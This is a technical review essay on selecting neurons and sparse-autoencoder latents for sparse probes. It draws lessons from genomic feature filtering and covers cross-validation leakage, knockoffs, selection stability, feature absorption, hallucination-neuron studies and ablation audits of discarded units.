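Talloen, Hochreiter and colleagues (2010) responded in *Filtering data from high-throughput experiments based on measurement reliability* that overall variance mixes biological differences with measurement noise, and that a 50% cutoff is arbitrary. They preferred to filter genes by reliability, meaning how consistent several measurements of the same signal are. Their filter keeps a gene only if its biological signal exceeds the noise, so the data determine how many genes remain. On the same leukaemia samples, it removed 73.6% of the genes. When both filters removed the same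 share of genes, they gave similar numbers of discoveries, so the main difference was the choice of threshold.

Applied to a neural network, this filter would keep nearly every unit that varies at all. Running the same model on the same text again gives almost the same activations, with small differences from rounding. Noise in a measured variable weakens its correlation with the label:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(σ²_signal/(σ²_signal + σ²_noise)).

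If a gene's signal has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, even a perfect correlation with the signal is measured as 0.32. For a neuron with the same small signal and no noise, the measured correlation is 1. Low variance in a neuron is therefore much weaker evidence that it is uninformative than low variance in a gene.

Sampling noise remains, because a different set of passages would give different class means. The closest equivalent to a weakly active gene is an SAE latent that rarely fires. More text solves that problem, and activations are usually much cheaper and faster to collect than patient samples.

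Running fewer tests also gives most probes little statistical benefit, for the same reason that shrinking the pool without using labels only modestly lowers the strongest chance correlation.

### Highly variable genes in single cells

Newer methods count the RNA molecules in individual cells, which lets researchers group thousands of cells into types. Before clustering, researchers usually keep only the "highly variable" genes, those whose variance is larger than expected for their average count. They account for the average because random sampling alone produces Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. A gene with a mean and variance of 10 therefore shows only sampling noise, while one with a mean of 1 and a variance of 5 varies for some other reason.

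The number of genes to keep is largely a convention. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of highly variable gene selection methods for single-cell RNA-sequencing*, kept 2,000 genes in every comparison because that is the default in Seurat, a popular software package. Zappia, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying*, found the best overall scores between 500 and 5,000 genes, so 2,000 is a reasonable default.

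The best number of genes depended on the metric. Scores for mixing cells from different experiments were highest with few genes, partly because cells that can't be told apart count as well mixed. Detecting cell types missing from the reference data needed more genes, since a selection based on known cells can omit the genes that distinguish unfamiliar ones. A feature screen built on French news articles could fail on French poetry for the same reason.

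Dollinger, Silkwood and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically principled feature selection for single cell transcriptomics*, show that an easy test can be misleading. They scored classifiers with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with known groups and about 0 for chance. For the common types of blood cell, classifiers built on 725 random genes scored about 0.8, compared with over 0.95 for 725 highly variable genes. But for regulatory T cells, which made up 1.8% of one group of T cells, random genes scored close to zero at every sample size, and using all 16,985 expressed genes didn't help.

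Most of the regulatory T cells formed a cluster with 3,220 highly variable genes, but not with 3,225. In another group, the top 100 genes separated the memory T cells, which were 9.3% of the total, but the software's default of 2,744 genes did not. By contrast, a subtype of retinal cell was easy to find with either 150 or 3,424 genes.

These abrupt failures are partly due to the clustering algorithm, whose result depended on its random starting point. Dollinger and colleagues think luck partly explains why the algorithm found a cluster of regulatory T cells when it used 350 genes. Clustering also has no labels from which to learn which genes are irrelevant, whereas an L1 probe can give an irrelevant unit a weight of zero, so extra units should do less harm to a probe. The warning about easy tests still applies, because a screen that works for separating French from English may fail for a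 rare or subtle property.

Zhao and colleagues compared 47 selection methods on 19 datasets and found that no single method was best throughout. Different families of methods chose sets of genes with little overlap. Hybrids, which rank each gene by its best position in two to five separate rankings, usually did better, and the top three methods overall were all hybrids. This supports keeping units that rank high on either a predictive score or attribution. But adding a poor ranking can make a hybrid worse. Performance fell in 9 of 11 comparisons when Zhao and colleagues added a ranking by average activity.

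In the comparison by Zappia and colleagues, the only method that used cell-type labels had the highest average score, but its results varied more between datasets than those of the other leading methods, so using labels doesn't guarantee a better selection.

The choice of test affects which method looks best. *Characterizing efficient feature selection for single-cell expression analysis* (2024) compared 11 methods and found conflicting results when it judged them by how well they recovered known marker genes and by how accurately they clustered cells. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for circular testing, because its cell-type labels came from an analysis that had itself selected highly variable genes. They relied instead on physically sorted cells and on other measurements from the same cells. Testing a neuron screen against a list of "important" neurons drawn only from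 those that passed the screen would be similarly circular.

Rare cell types are a separate problem. *CellSIUS provides sensitive and specific detection of rare cell populations* (2019) tested common methods on a known mixture of eight human cell lines and found that they handled rare populations poorly. Zhao and colleagues mostly leave rare types to a separate class of methods, although their best hybrids also did well on them. They suggest adding a specialised ranking to the hybrid. This would also make sense for latents that rarely fire.

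### Essential genes with stable activity

Zappia and colleagues used 200 stably expressed genes as a negative control because such genes should not distinguish cell types. That is sensible for prediction, but a stably expressed gene can still be necessary for the cell to live. Deleting such a gene is like zero-ablating a unit whose activation has a large mean and little variance.

Some of the best evidence comes from yeast. In *Noise Minimization in Eukaryotic Gene Expression* (2004), Fraser, Hirsh and colleagues studied expression noise, the random variation in a protein's production between genetically identical cells. A cell can make the same amount of protein from many RNA copies, each used a few times, or from a few copies, each used many times. Using many copies produces less noise but takes more energy. The researchers predicted that cells would do this more for essential genes, those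 whose deletion kills the cell.

The researchers sorted the genes into 15 groups with similar rates of protein production, then divided each group into thirds by how often the cell used each RNA copy. In 14 of the 15 groups, the low-noise third contained significantly more essential genes than the high-noise third. Across 4,746 genes, the harm from deleting a gene had a partial correlation of 0.275 with the low-noise strategy, controlling for protein production. The tendency is clear but not strong, so many genes don't follow it.

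Fraser and colleagues inferred the noise from a model, but later studies measured it. The review *How does evolution tune biological noise?* (2014) describes measurements of about 4,000 yeast proteins that confirmed low noise in essential genes. *Coupling Between Noise and Plasticity in E. coli* (2013) cites the same pattern in bacteria. The pattern has exceptions because noise also depends on how active a gene is. *The one-message-per-cell-cycle rule* (2023) notes that the least active essential genes have the most noise.

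Natural selection is a likely explanation, because a random shortage of an essential protein can harm or kill the cell. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* (2023) reports a metabolic model in which expression noise lowers the average fitness of cells by at least 25%. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of essential genes could produce the pattern.

Expression noise is random variation between identical cells, while a neuron's variance comes from differences in the input. Training also differs from natural selection, so we can't use the yeast results to estimate how many low-variance neurons in a neural network are important. The results do show that low variation and a severe knockout effect can systematically occur together in a complex system, which is a good reason not to treat a unit's stability as evidence that it is dispensable.

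### Leakage from the held-out data

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, then tests the probe on each part after fitting it to the others. The score is misleading if the screen has already used the labels of the held-out examples. Ambroise and McLachlan warned in 2002 that selecting features on the full dataset typically makes a classifier's error look too low, as Moscovich and Rosset (2019) recount in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*.

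The effect can be large even with thousands of examples. Suppose a researcher has 6,000 examples from two equally common classes, and 10,000 independent neurons that are unrelated to the class label. The researcher uses all the examples to pick the 1,024 neurons with the largest standardised class differences, then cross-validates a simple classifier. In each round, the classifier adds up the 1,024 activations, reversing the sign of those that are lower on positive training examples than on negative ones.

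On average, each selected neuron has a chance correlation of about 0.027 with the label. The held-out examples helped produce this tiny correlation, so it persists when the classifier is tested. Added over 1,024 neurons, it gives an accuracy of about 80%, although the classifier would score 50% on new data. Correlations among real neurons would usually reduce this inflation, and repeating the screen within each training set removes it.

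Many statisticians believed unsupervised screens were safe to run on the full dataset. Moscovich and Rosset quote a standard textbook that explicitly allows selecting the 1,000 highest-variance variables before cross-validation. They also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction and found that seven appeared to do unsupervised preprocessing on the full dataset first.

In their simulations, they kept the eight highest-variance variables out of 100 or 1,000 and fitted a linear regression. Selecting the variables before splitting the data made the estimated error too high. An extreme value in a held-out example increases that variable's variance, which makes the variable more likely to be selected. The held-out examples therefore tend to have more extreme values of the selected variables than new examples would, which makes them harder to predict. In one setting with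 20 to 25 training examples, the regression looked worse than always predicting zero, even though it was better on new data.

The bias can also make the error look too low. Moscovich and Rosset grouped categories that appeared fewer than a set number of times, with the count including the held-out examples. Each held-out example then helped its own category reach the minimum, an advantage that a new example wouldn't have. In a noiseless case with n training examples, C categories and a minimum of two, the bias was about

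−(n/C)exp(−n/C).

When n equals C, this is −0.37, on a scale where always predicting the overall average gives an error of about 1. A minimum firing count for SAE latents could cause a similar bias, because firing on a held-out passage makes a latent more likely to pass the screen.

For large probing datasets, the bias is probably small. Moscovich and Rosset prove, for one simplified model, that the bias disappears as the number of examples, n, grows while the number of variables, p, stays fixed. If p grows while n stays fixed, the bias approaches p/n. But the outcome's variance is about p, so the bias is about 1/n of the variance, or 10% with 10 examples and 0.1% with 1,000. In their simulations, the relative bias was larger when variables sometimes took extreme values, as SAE latents do.

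Researchers can avoid the problem by fitting every step on the training examples alone, including the means and standard deviations used to standardise activations, then applying those steps unchanged to the held-out examples. They can also run an unsupervised screen on a separate collection of general text, so that the choice of units doesn't depend on the test data. If they use held-out accuracy to choose a cap, they should measure the final accuracy on a third set of examples that wasn't used to make that choice.

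### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Even if a screen has no leakage, the probe may select some units by chance. The knockoffs method estimates how many by giving each unit an artificial competitor, called a knockoff. The researcher generates the knockoff without using the labels, and it has the same statistical relationships with the other units as the original. More precisely, swapping any set of units with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the units and knockoffs unchanged.

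The researcher fits an L1 probe to the real units and their knockoffs together and computes

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the weight of unit j and β̃_j is the weight of its knockoff. If unit j adds nothing to the prediction, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W_j at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W_j at or above t. The method selects all units with W_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

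(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t)/(number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled by positive or negative sentiment. Enkhbayar first kept the 512 latents with the largest average absolute activation, then selected 129 of them at a target FDR of 10%. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W_j at or below the negative of the threshold.

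The first cut discarded 98.4% of the latents. It ignores the labels, so it doesn't favour chance associations with sentiment, but it is biased towards latents that fire often or strongly. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important ones. The latent with the third-largest W_j supports this concern, because it was informative despite firing on only 5.2% of the sentences.

The screen also changes which units count as null. A unit is null if it adds no information about the label beyond the other units in the test. Suppose latent A detects negative reviews and latent B is a noisier copy of it. If both pass the screen, B is null. If the screen drops A, B is no longer null, and the method can correctly select it without readers of the results knowing that a better latent existed.

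FDR control limits the share of false discoveries among the selected latents, but it doesn't limit how many useful latents the method misses. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and the rest don't, but the claim about the rest doesn't follow. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of W_j as signs of misleading latents, although the method treats them as the result of chance.

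The 10% figure is also open to doubt, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution. Many latents are zero on most sentences, while their normal knockoffs vary from sentence to sentence and can be negative. This violates the guarantee's requirement that the latents and their knockoffs be interchangeable. The only reported accuracy, 77.4%, is on the training data. Testing the selected latents on new reviews would be a useful check, as would running the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which should usually select nothing.

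Even perfect knockoffs protect only against chance, not against a skewed dataset in which every French text is a parliamentary speech. Enkhbayar accepts that they also don't identify the units the model needs. A knockoff test for French neurons should normally leave out neuron 7,204.

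## Fitting the sparse probe and testing whether its selection is stable

A sparse probe can also discard units that pass the screen. In the layer of 10,000 neurons, the cap kept 1,024, and the 5-sparse probe then gave zero weight to all but five of those. The cap drops a neuron because its class means are close together, while the probe often drops one because other neurons already carry its information. In that case, raising the cap will not bring the neuron back.

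### How an L1 penalty chooses between similar neurons

Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and are equally good predictors of the label y. In one sample, A happens to have a correlation of 0.500 with the label and B a correlation of 0.498. The researcher standardises everything and fits a linear regression with an L1 penalty, minimising the average of

½(y − w_A a_A − w_B a_B)² + λ(|w_A| + |w_B|).

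With λ = 0.3, A gets a weight of 0.2 and B gets exactly zero. Once A has its weight, the covariance between B and the unexplained part of the label is 0.498 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.3. This does not exceed λ, so giving B any weight would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the loss.

If the next sample reverses the two correlations, B gets the 0.2 and A gets zero. With 500 examples, chance produces a gap of 0.002 or more roughly 70% of the time, so most samples lead to a probe with only one of the two neurons, and either is equally likely. The fit is deterministic for a given sample, but which neuron it selects depends on sampling noise and is unrelated to which one the model uses.

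An L2 penalty spreads the weight across A and B instead. Replacing the L1 term with 0.15 times the sum of squared weights gives A a weight of 0.22 and B a weight of 0.21. The elastic net uses both penalties and here gives weights of 0.09 and 0.08. Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed it in 2005, partly because selection under an L1 penalty is arbitrary within groups of correlated features.

### Removing duplicates before the probe

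Some researchers remove correlated units before they fit the probe. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* defines the distance between two units as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation, groups nearby units into clusters, and keeps one randomly chosen unit from each cluster. A distance threshold of 0.7 removed 85% of the units in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet, another text model, without lowering average accuracy.

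A filter like this chooses between A and B at random before the researcher fits the probe. If it keeps A, later probes can select A but not B, so the selection looks perfectly stable however often the researcher refits the probe. The instability reappears only if the researcher also repeats the clustering and the random draw.

The threshold can also group units that are far from duplicates. At a distance of 0.7, two units with a correlation of only 0.3 can share a cluster, although each explains just 9% of the other's variance. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the filter does not harm prediction, but it is not evidence that the model could do without the other 85%. A researcher who needs such a filter should save the cluster memberships and report each selected unit with its cluster.

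### The hallucination-neuron claim

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, meaning give a plausible but false answer. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured each neuron's contribution at a token as

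|a_j|‖w_j‖/‖m‖,

where a_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is its vector of outgoing weights and m is the MLP layer's whole output. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer, fitted an L1 probe to all the neurons at once and kept those with positive weights.

Unlike variance, this score does not change when a gated neuron is rescaled. But it ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron at 3 on true answers and −3 on false ones gets the same score on both. No probe can recover that difference from the score, so the choice of feature can discard a unit before any screen runs.

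Across six models, the selected neurons classified answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, versus 56–68% for equal numbers of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This steers the selection away from neurons that the model needs for all its answers, as it needs neuron 7,204 for both languages.

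In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They gave the probe all 348,160 MLP neurons, with no variance filter or cap. In Gemma 3 4B, it selected 4 to 10 neurons per dataset, compared with about 35 in the original study, which used different labels and a different penalty. The probes still predicted hallucination, with AUCs of 0.81 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), 0.97 on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.63 on general web questions (NQ-Open).

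They then ran five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for claiming that particular neurons are responsible for a behaviour. The table gives the three that use a single dataset and no intervention. To compute the Jaccard overlap, they refitted the probe to five bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original data.

| Diagnostic in Gemma 3 4B | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
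|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | Over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between bootstrap selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

So 19 of the 22 selected neurons have a close correlate that the probe left out. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten neurons means that they share about six. This is far from random, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. Still, a different sample would replace about four of the ten neurons on a published list.

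The correlations are harder to interpret than the overlaps. Every neuron's score in a layer is divided by the same ‖m‖, so the scores can rise and fall together even if the activations do not. Cavus and colleagues also do not report how many unselected neurons have a correlate above 0.7, so the selected ones may not be unusual. The comparison with an L2 penalty adds little independent evidence, because that penalty spreads weight over a correlated group, and a large group may have no highly ranked member. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines.

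The fourth diagnostic is an intervention that sets the selected neurons to zero. This lowered accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a drop of 2.4 points. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only 1.0 point of the drop is specific to the selection. The significance test compared suppression with no intervention, so whether that 1.0-point difference is statistically significant remains unknown.

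The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons promote hallucination, suppressing them should make the answers more accurate, but it lowered accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered it slightly, to 49.0%. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights, so they may have suppressed some that accompany true answers. They acknowledge that they did not check for general damage to the model.

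The last diagnostic compares selections across datasets and models. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The probe fitted on NQ-Open nevertheless had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, so a probe can work on new data even when refitting it there would select entirely different neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found less transfer between more distant subjects, such as law, moral judgement and computer code. Average AUC fell from 0.78 within a subject to 0.56 across subjects. Its selections were about as unstable, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.47 between random seeds.

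Other neurons carry much of the same information. In *NeuroActiSep*, probes on thousands of random neurons slightly outperformed probes on equal numbers of top-ranked ones in all three models tested, probably because many of the top-ranked neurons duplicate one another. A neuron's absence from the hallucination list is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant. Screening cannot explain the instability that Cavus and colleagues found, because they did not use a screen.

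### How the penalty and the sample size affect stability

Blicharz and Grunwald did not screen units either, but their selections were steadier. For each text generator, they fitted the L1 probe 15 times, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds, and called a unit stable if the probe selected it at least 12 times. Of the units ever selected, 60 of 106 were stable for GPT-4 text and 60 of 146 for GPT-2 text. The average Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.67–0.76 across the six generators.

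These figures are not directly comparable with those for hallucination neurons. Any two of the 15 training sets share about 75–80% of their examples, whereas two bootstrap samples share only about 63% of their distinct examples. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty and sample size that gave the highest overlap for the least stable generator, among settings that selected at least 50 units. The overlap depended strongly on both choices. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 text, with the average number of selected units in brackets. C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a small C means a strong penalty.

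| C | 1,000 examples | 3,500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 0.93 (14) |
| 0.005 | 0.29 (3) | 0.53 (49) | 0.68 (103) |
| 0.05 | 0.19 (118) | 0.31 (307) | 0.49 (505) |

Two of the perfect scores are meaningless because the probe selected no units in any run, and two empty sets count as identical. Overlap scores should therefore be reported with the number of selected units. Where the probe selected units, the selection was more stable with more data and less stable with a weaker penalty. The number of selected units grows with the sample because C multiplies a sum over examples, so the same C means a weaker penalty in a larger dataset.

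Even a stable L1 selection leaves out most of the informative units. Blicharz and Grunwald also ranked units individually by AUC, and the sets this produced had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.05–0.19 with the L1 selections. For four of the generators, the AUC ranking selected 238–784 units and the L1 probe selected 58–74. Replacing the values of the L1-selected units with averages lowered the accuracy of a probe on all 9,216 units by at most 0.11 points, while doing the same to the AUC-selected units lowered it by 0.52–6.90 points. Blicharz and Grunwald prefer the L1 selection because it is smaller and easier to interpret. But a researcher who wants to remove the signal needs the larger set, because removing only the L1 selection leaves too many copies of it in place.

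### Feature absorption

A selection can also be stable and still miss the latent that matters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAE latents for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and identifies them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

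They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction must fire both latents at a strength of 1 on the word "short", giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent can reconstruct the same vector alone by firing at √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. The S latent then must not fire on "short" but can still fire on "snake". In a small simulation with four features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

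Chanin and colleagues used ablation to show the problem in the real model. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word and measured its score for the correct letter minus the average score for the others. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. They then removed only the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, which came from a linear probe on the full activations. After that, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model relied on the absorbed component to identify the first letter.

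Resampling would probably not reveal latent 1085. Latent 6510 is the best single latent for S in almost any sample, so the probe would keep selecting it. Latent 1085 fires only on variants of one word, so it has a small difference of class means and a low firing rate, and many screens would drop it. Allowing the probe a second latent helps when an SAE has split a concept into two large parts, such as capital and lower-case L, but helps little when dozens of words each have their own absorbing latent.

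To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the latents selected by a sparse probe activate. They counted a token only if one other latent had clearly the largest ablation effect, as estimated from gradients, and its direction partly aligned with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also concludes from SAEBench results that sparser SAEs show more absorption. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token.

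*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a newer score that avoids ablation. The score measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from latents outside the selected set. It can therefore count partial absorption, but without ablation it doesn't show that those latents affect the output. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that the directions for a general concept and for its specific cases have comparable causal effects, which suggests ablating the general latent together with the specific ones.

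Other researchers try to prevent absorption during training. *C²R* (2026) penalises SAEs that spread one feature over several latents, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of words that often occur together. The second method also improved probes on unfamiliar data. For a trained SAE, the researcher can list the positive examples on which no selected latent is active, then ablate the latents that are active on those examples.

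### Reporting selection frequencies

To measure how stable the whole procedure is, the researcher should repeat the scaling, the screen, any removal of duplicates and the probe fitting on resampled data. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this for the probe in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, when they looked for neurons linked to invented references in a model with 1.77 million MLP neurons. They combined an elastic-net probe with stability selection, which refits the probe on many random subsamples and keeps the units it selects most consistently.

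A fixed cutoff, such as selection in 60% of runs, can itself drop important neurons. If an L1 probe selects neuron A in 52 of 100 runs and a correlated neuron B in the other 48, both miss the cutoff, even though every run selected one of them. The elastic net reduces this risk because it tends to keep both. The researcher can also count how often the probe selects at least one member of each correlated cluster.

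Two counts per unit are enough to show where it usually drops out. The table gives made-up results for 100 runs.

| Neuron | Runs in which it passes the screen | Runs in which the probe selects it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 52 | B often takes its place |
| B | 100 | 48 | A often takes its place |
| C | 35 | 33 | It is close to the screen's cutoff |
| D | 100 | 3 | It adds little to the other neurons |
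| 7,204 | 2 | 0 | The screen removes it |

Raising the cap would help neuron C but not neuron D. If the researcher had run the screen only once, on all the data, C would have passed either every time or never, and the researcher would not have known it was borderline. Repeating the screen on each training sample also prevents leakage into the held-out scores.

As when shuffling labels, the researcher should resample whole passages or questions, not single tokens. If each sample contains half of the data, the researcher should double C to keep the same balance between the loss and the penalty. A selection frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 points with 100, so five bootstrap samples can show that a selection is unstable but give little information about any one neuron.

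## Testing the discarded units by ablation and reporting the result

Refitting the probe on resampled data shows how reliably the screen removes neuron 7,204, but not whether the model depends on that neuron. To find out, the researcher has to change the discarded units in the model and measure the output. Ablating all 8,976 of them may be feasible for a single layer, where using 20,000 tokens of French text per ablation means running the model on about 180 million tokens. Ablating all 348,160 MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B would take about 7 billion tokens, so larger studies need an audit that tests only some of the discarded units.

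### The audit in four steps

The researcher first chooses an output to measure, such as the loss on French text, and the smallest effect that will count as important. The audit then has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every unit in the layer, including the survivors.
2. Ablate the discarded units with the highest attributions, say the top 200.
3. Ablate a random sample of the remaining discarded units, say 300.
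4. Ablate discarded units in groups.

Attribution comes first because it takes little computation and predicted the effects of single ablations well in experiments by Guo and colleagues. Ablating a random sample can find units that attribution missed, and ablating groups can find units that compensate for one another. Scoring the kept units too shows how the discarded ones compare. For example, discarded neuron 7,204 might rank 12th out of 10,000, above nearly all the neurons that the screen kept.

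The scores should be averages of absolute values. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest, the signed average is zero, although the neuron affects every prompt.

A p-value alone is a poor test of importance. With 300 ablations, some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researcher should also require a minimum effect size and confirm any apparent effects on new passages.

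### How much a random sample rules out

Suppose M of the N discarded neurons are important, and the researcher ablates n of the N at random. The probability of missing all M is about

(1 − n/N)^M.

With N = 8,976 and n = 300, this falls to 5% when M is about 88. So if none of the 300 ablations has an effect, the discarded set could still contain up to about 88 important neurons at 95% confidence. Ruling out 10 or more takes about 2,300 ablations, and ruling out even one takes 8,528, nearly all of the discarded neurons.

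If the researcher has already ablated the 200 neurons with the highest attributions, the sample comes from the other 8,776, and the limit falls only from 88 to 86. The early ablations are valuable because random sampling finds important neurons slowly. If 20 of the 8,976 neurons are important, a sample of 300 has only an even chance of including any of them.

These limits assume that ablating an important neuron always has a detectable effect. If it does so only 80% of the time, perhaps because the test passages are too few or too similar, the limit rises from 88 to about 110. If two of the 300 ablations have an effect, the best estimate is 60 important neurons, but there could be as many as about 185.

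If 300 ablations have no effect, the upper limit on important units stays near 1% of the discarded units, however many were discarded. In a pool of 348,160 neurons, up to about 3,460 of the discarded ones could still be important.

### Why attribution misses some units

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for units with large effects but low attributions in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They replaced each unit's activation with its value on a different prompt (activation patching) and compared the real effects with the gradient estimates. They worried less about false positives, which are exposed by directly testing the top-ranked units, than about false negatives, which stay hidden unless someone tests the low-ranked units too.

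One cause of false negatives is saturation. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token receives almost all the attention. If there are two tokens and a patch would lower the weight on one from 0.999 to 0.5, the gradient at 0.999 predicts a fall of only 0.007, about a seventieth of the real change. Kramár and colleagues correct this for queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention weights, by recomputing the weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. MLP neurons don't need this correction, but the researcher should compute their attributions from activations taken after the nonlinearity, because it also has flat regions.

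Cancellation matters more for MLP neurons. A neuron can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the attribution is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues' correction for cancellation, runs one backward pass per layer with the gradient through that layer's output blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 24-layer model where the indirect effect passes through one later layer, GradDrop would raise the estimate in this example from 0.01 to about 0.05. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

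Averaging over many prompts also reduces the problem, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The AtP\* paper therefore recommends plain attribution for MLP neurons when the researcher has a large set of prompts, and AtP\* for a single pair of prompts.

Neither version guarantees that it has found every important unit, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch many random subsets of units at once. For each unit, they subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects add up, this difference estimates the unit's effect, and every patched subset gives information about every unit. They then use t-tests to find the smallest θ that supports a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no unit outside the top 1,024 has an effect above θ".

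This complements the audit's random sample, which limits how many important units could remain but not how large their effects could be. However, the bound can be wrong when units interact, for example when one can replace another.

### Newer corrections to attribution

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network rather than in the unit's own activation function. Their correction adds a second-order term:

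effect ≈ gδ + ½hδ²,

where δ is the change in the activation, and g and h are the slope and curvature of the output with respect to it. In the earlier example with F = x²/4, zeroing an activation of 2 changes the output by −1, but attribution gives −2. The curvature is ½, so the second term is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1, which makes the estimate exact.

Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the unit's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the local curvature made the estimates worse. Even a correction based on the whole-network curvature has limited use for single neurons, because it needs an extra backward pass for each neuron, while an exact ablation needs only a forward pass.

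Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the exact measurements already made in an audit to correct the estimates for unmeasured neurons. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign, so they measured a sample of neurons from across the attribution ranking and added the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. They used the rest of the 256 measurements allowed per layer on the neurons with the highest attributions. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation only on the top-ranked neurons. But adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate does not change their signed order, so the method is better at estimating the size of effects than at finding a particular missed neuron.

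*RelP* (2025) changes the backward pass instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes one of its rules, which halves the gradients through the product in a gated MLP. For a product of two factors u and v, the usual calculation attributes uv to each factor, or 2uv in total, although zeroing both removes only uv. Halving the gradients reduces the total to uv.

No scoring method removes the dependence on the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) scored the connections between model components with a method that tracks how each activation changes between two inputs. Its selections were at least as stable as those of an earlier method when new examples came from the same sentence template. But in GPT-2 small, the connections selected for two groups of templates barely overlapped, even though both groups tested subject-verb agreement. An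 audit that uses only French news reports could therefore miss neurons that matter for French dialogue.

### Why a lack of effect is weak evidence

Ablating a single neuron tends to have less effect in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed single neurons that respond to French. In Pythia-70M, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In Pythia-6.9B, which has about 524,000, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. Under a fixed threshold of a 1% increase in loss, the French neuron in Pythia-70M would count as important but the one in Pythia-6.9B would not.

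A better threshold is the typical effect of ablating the neurons the probe selected, as long as that effect is clearly above zero. A discarded neuron with a larger effect matters more to the measured output than a typical neuron in the published result.

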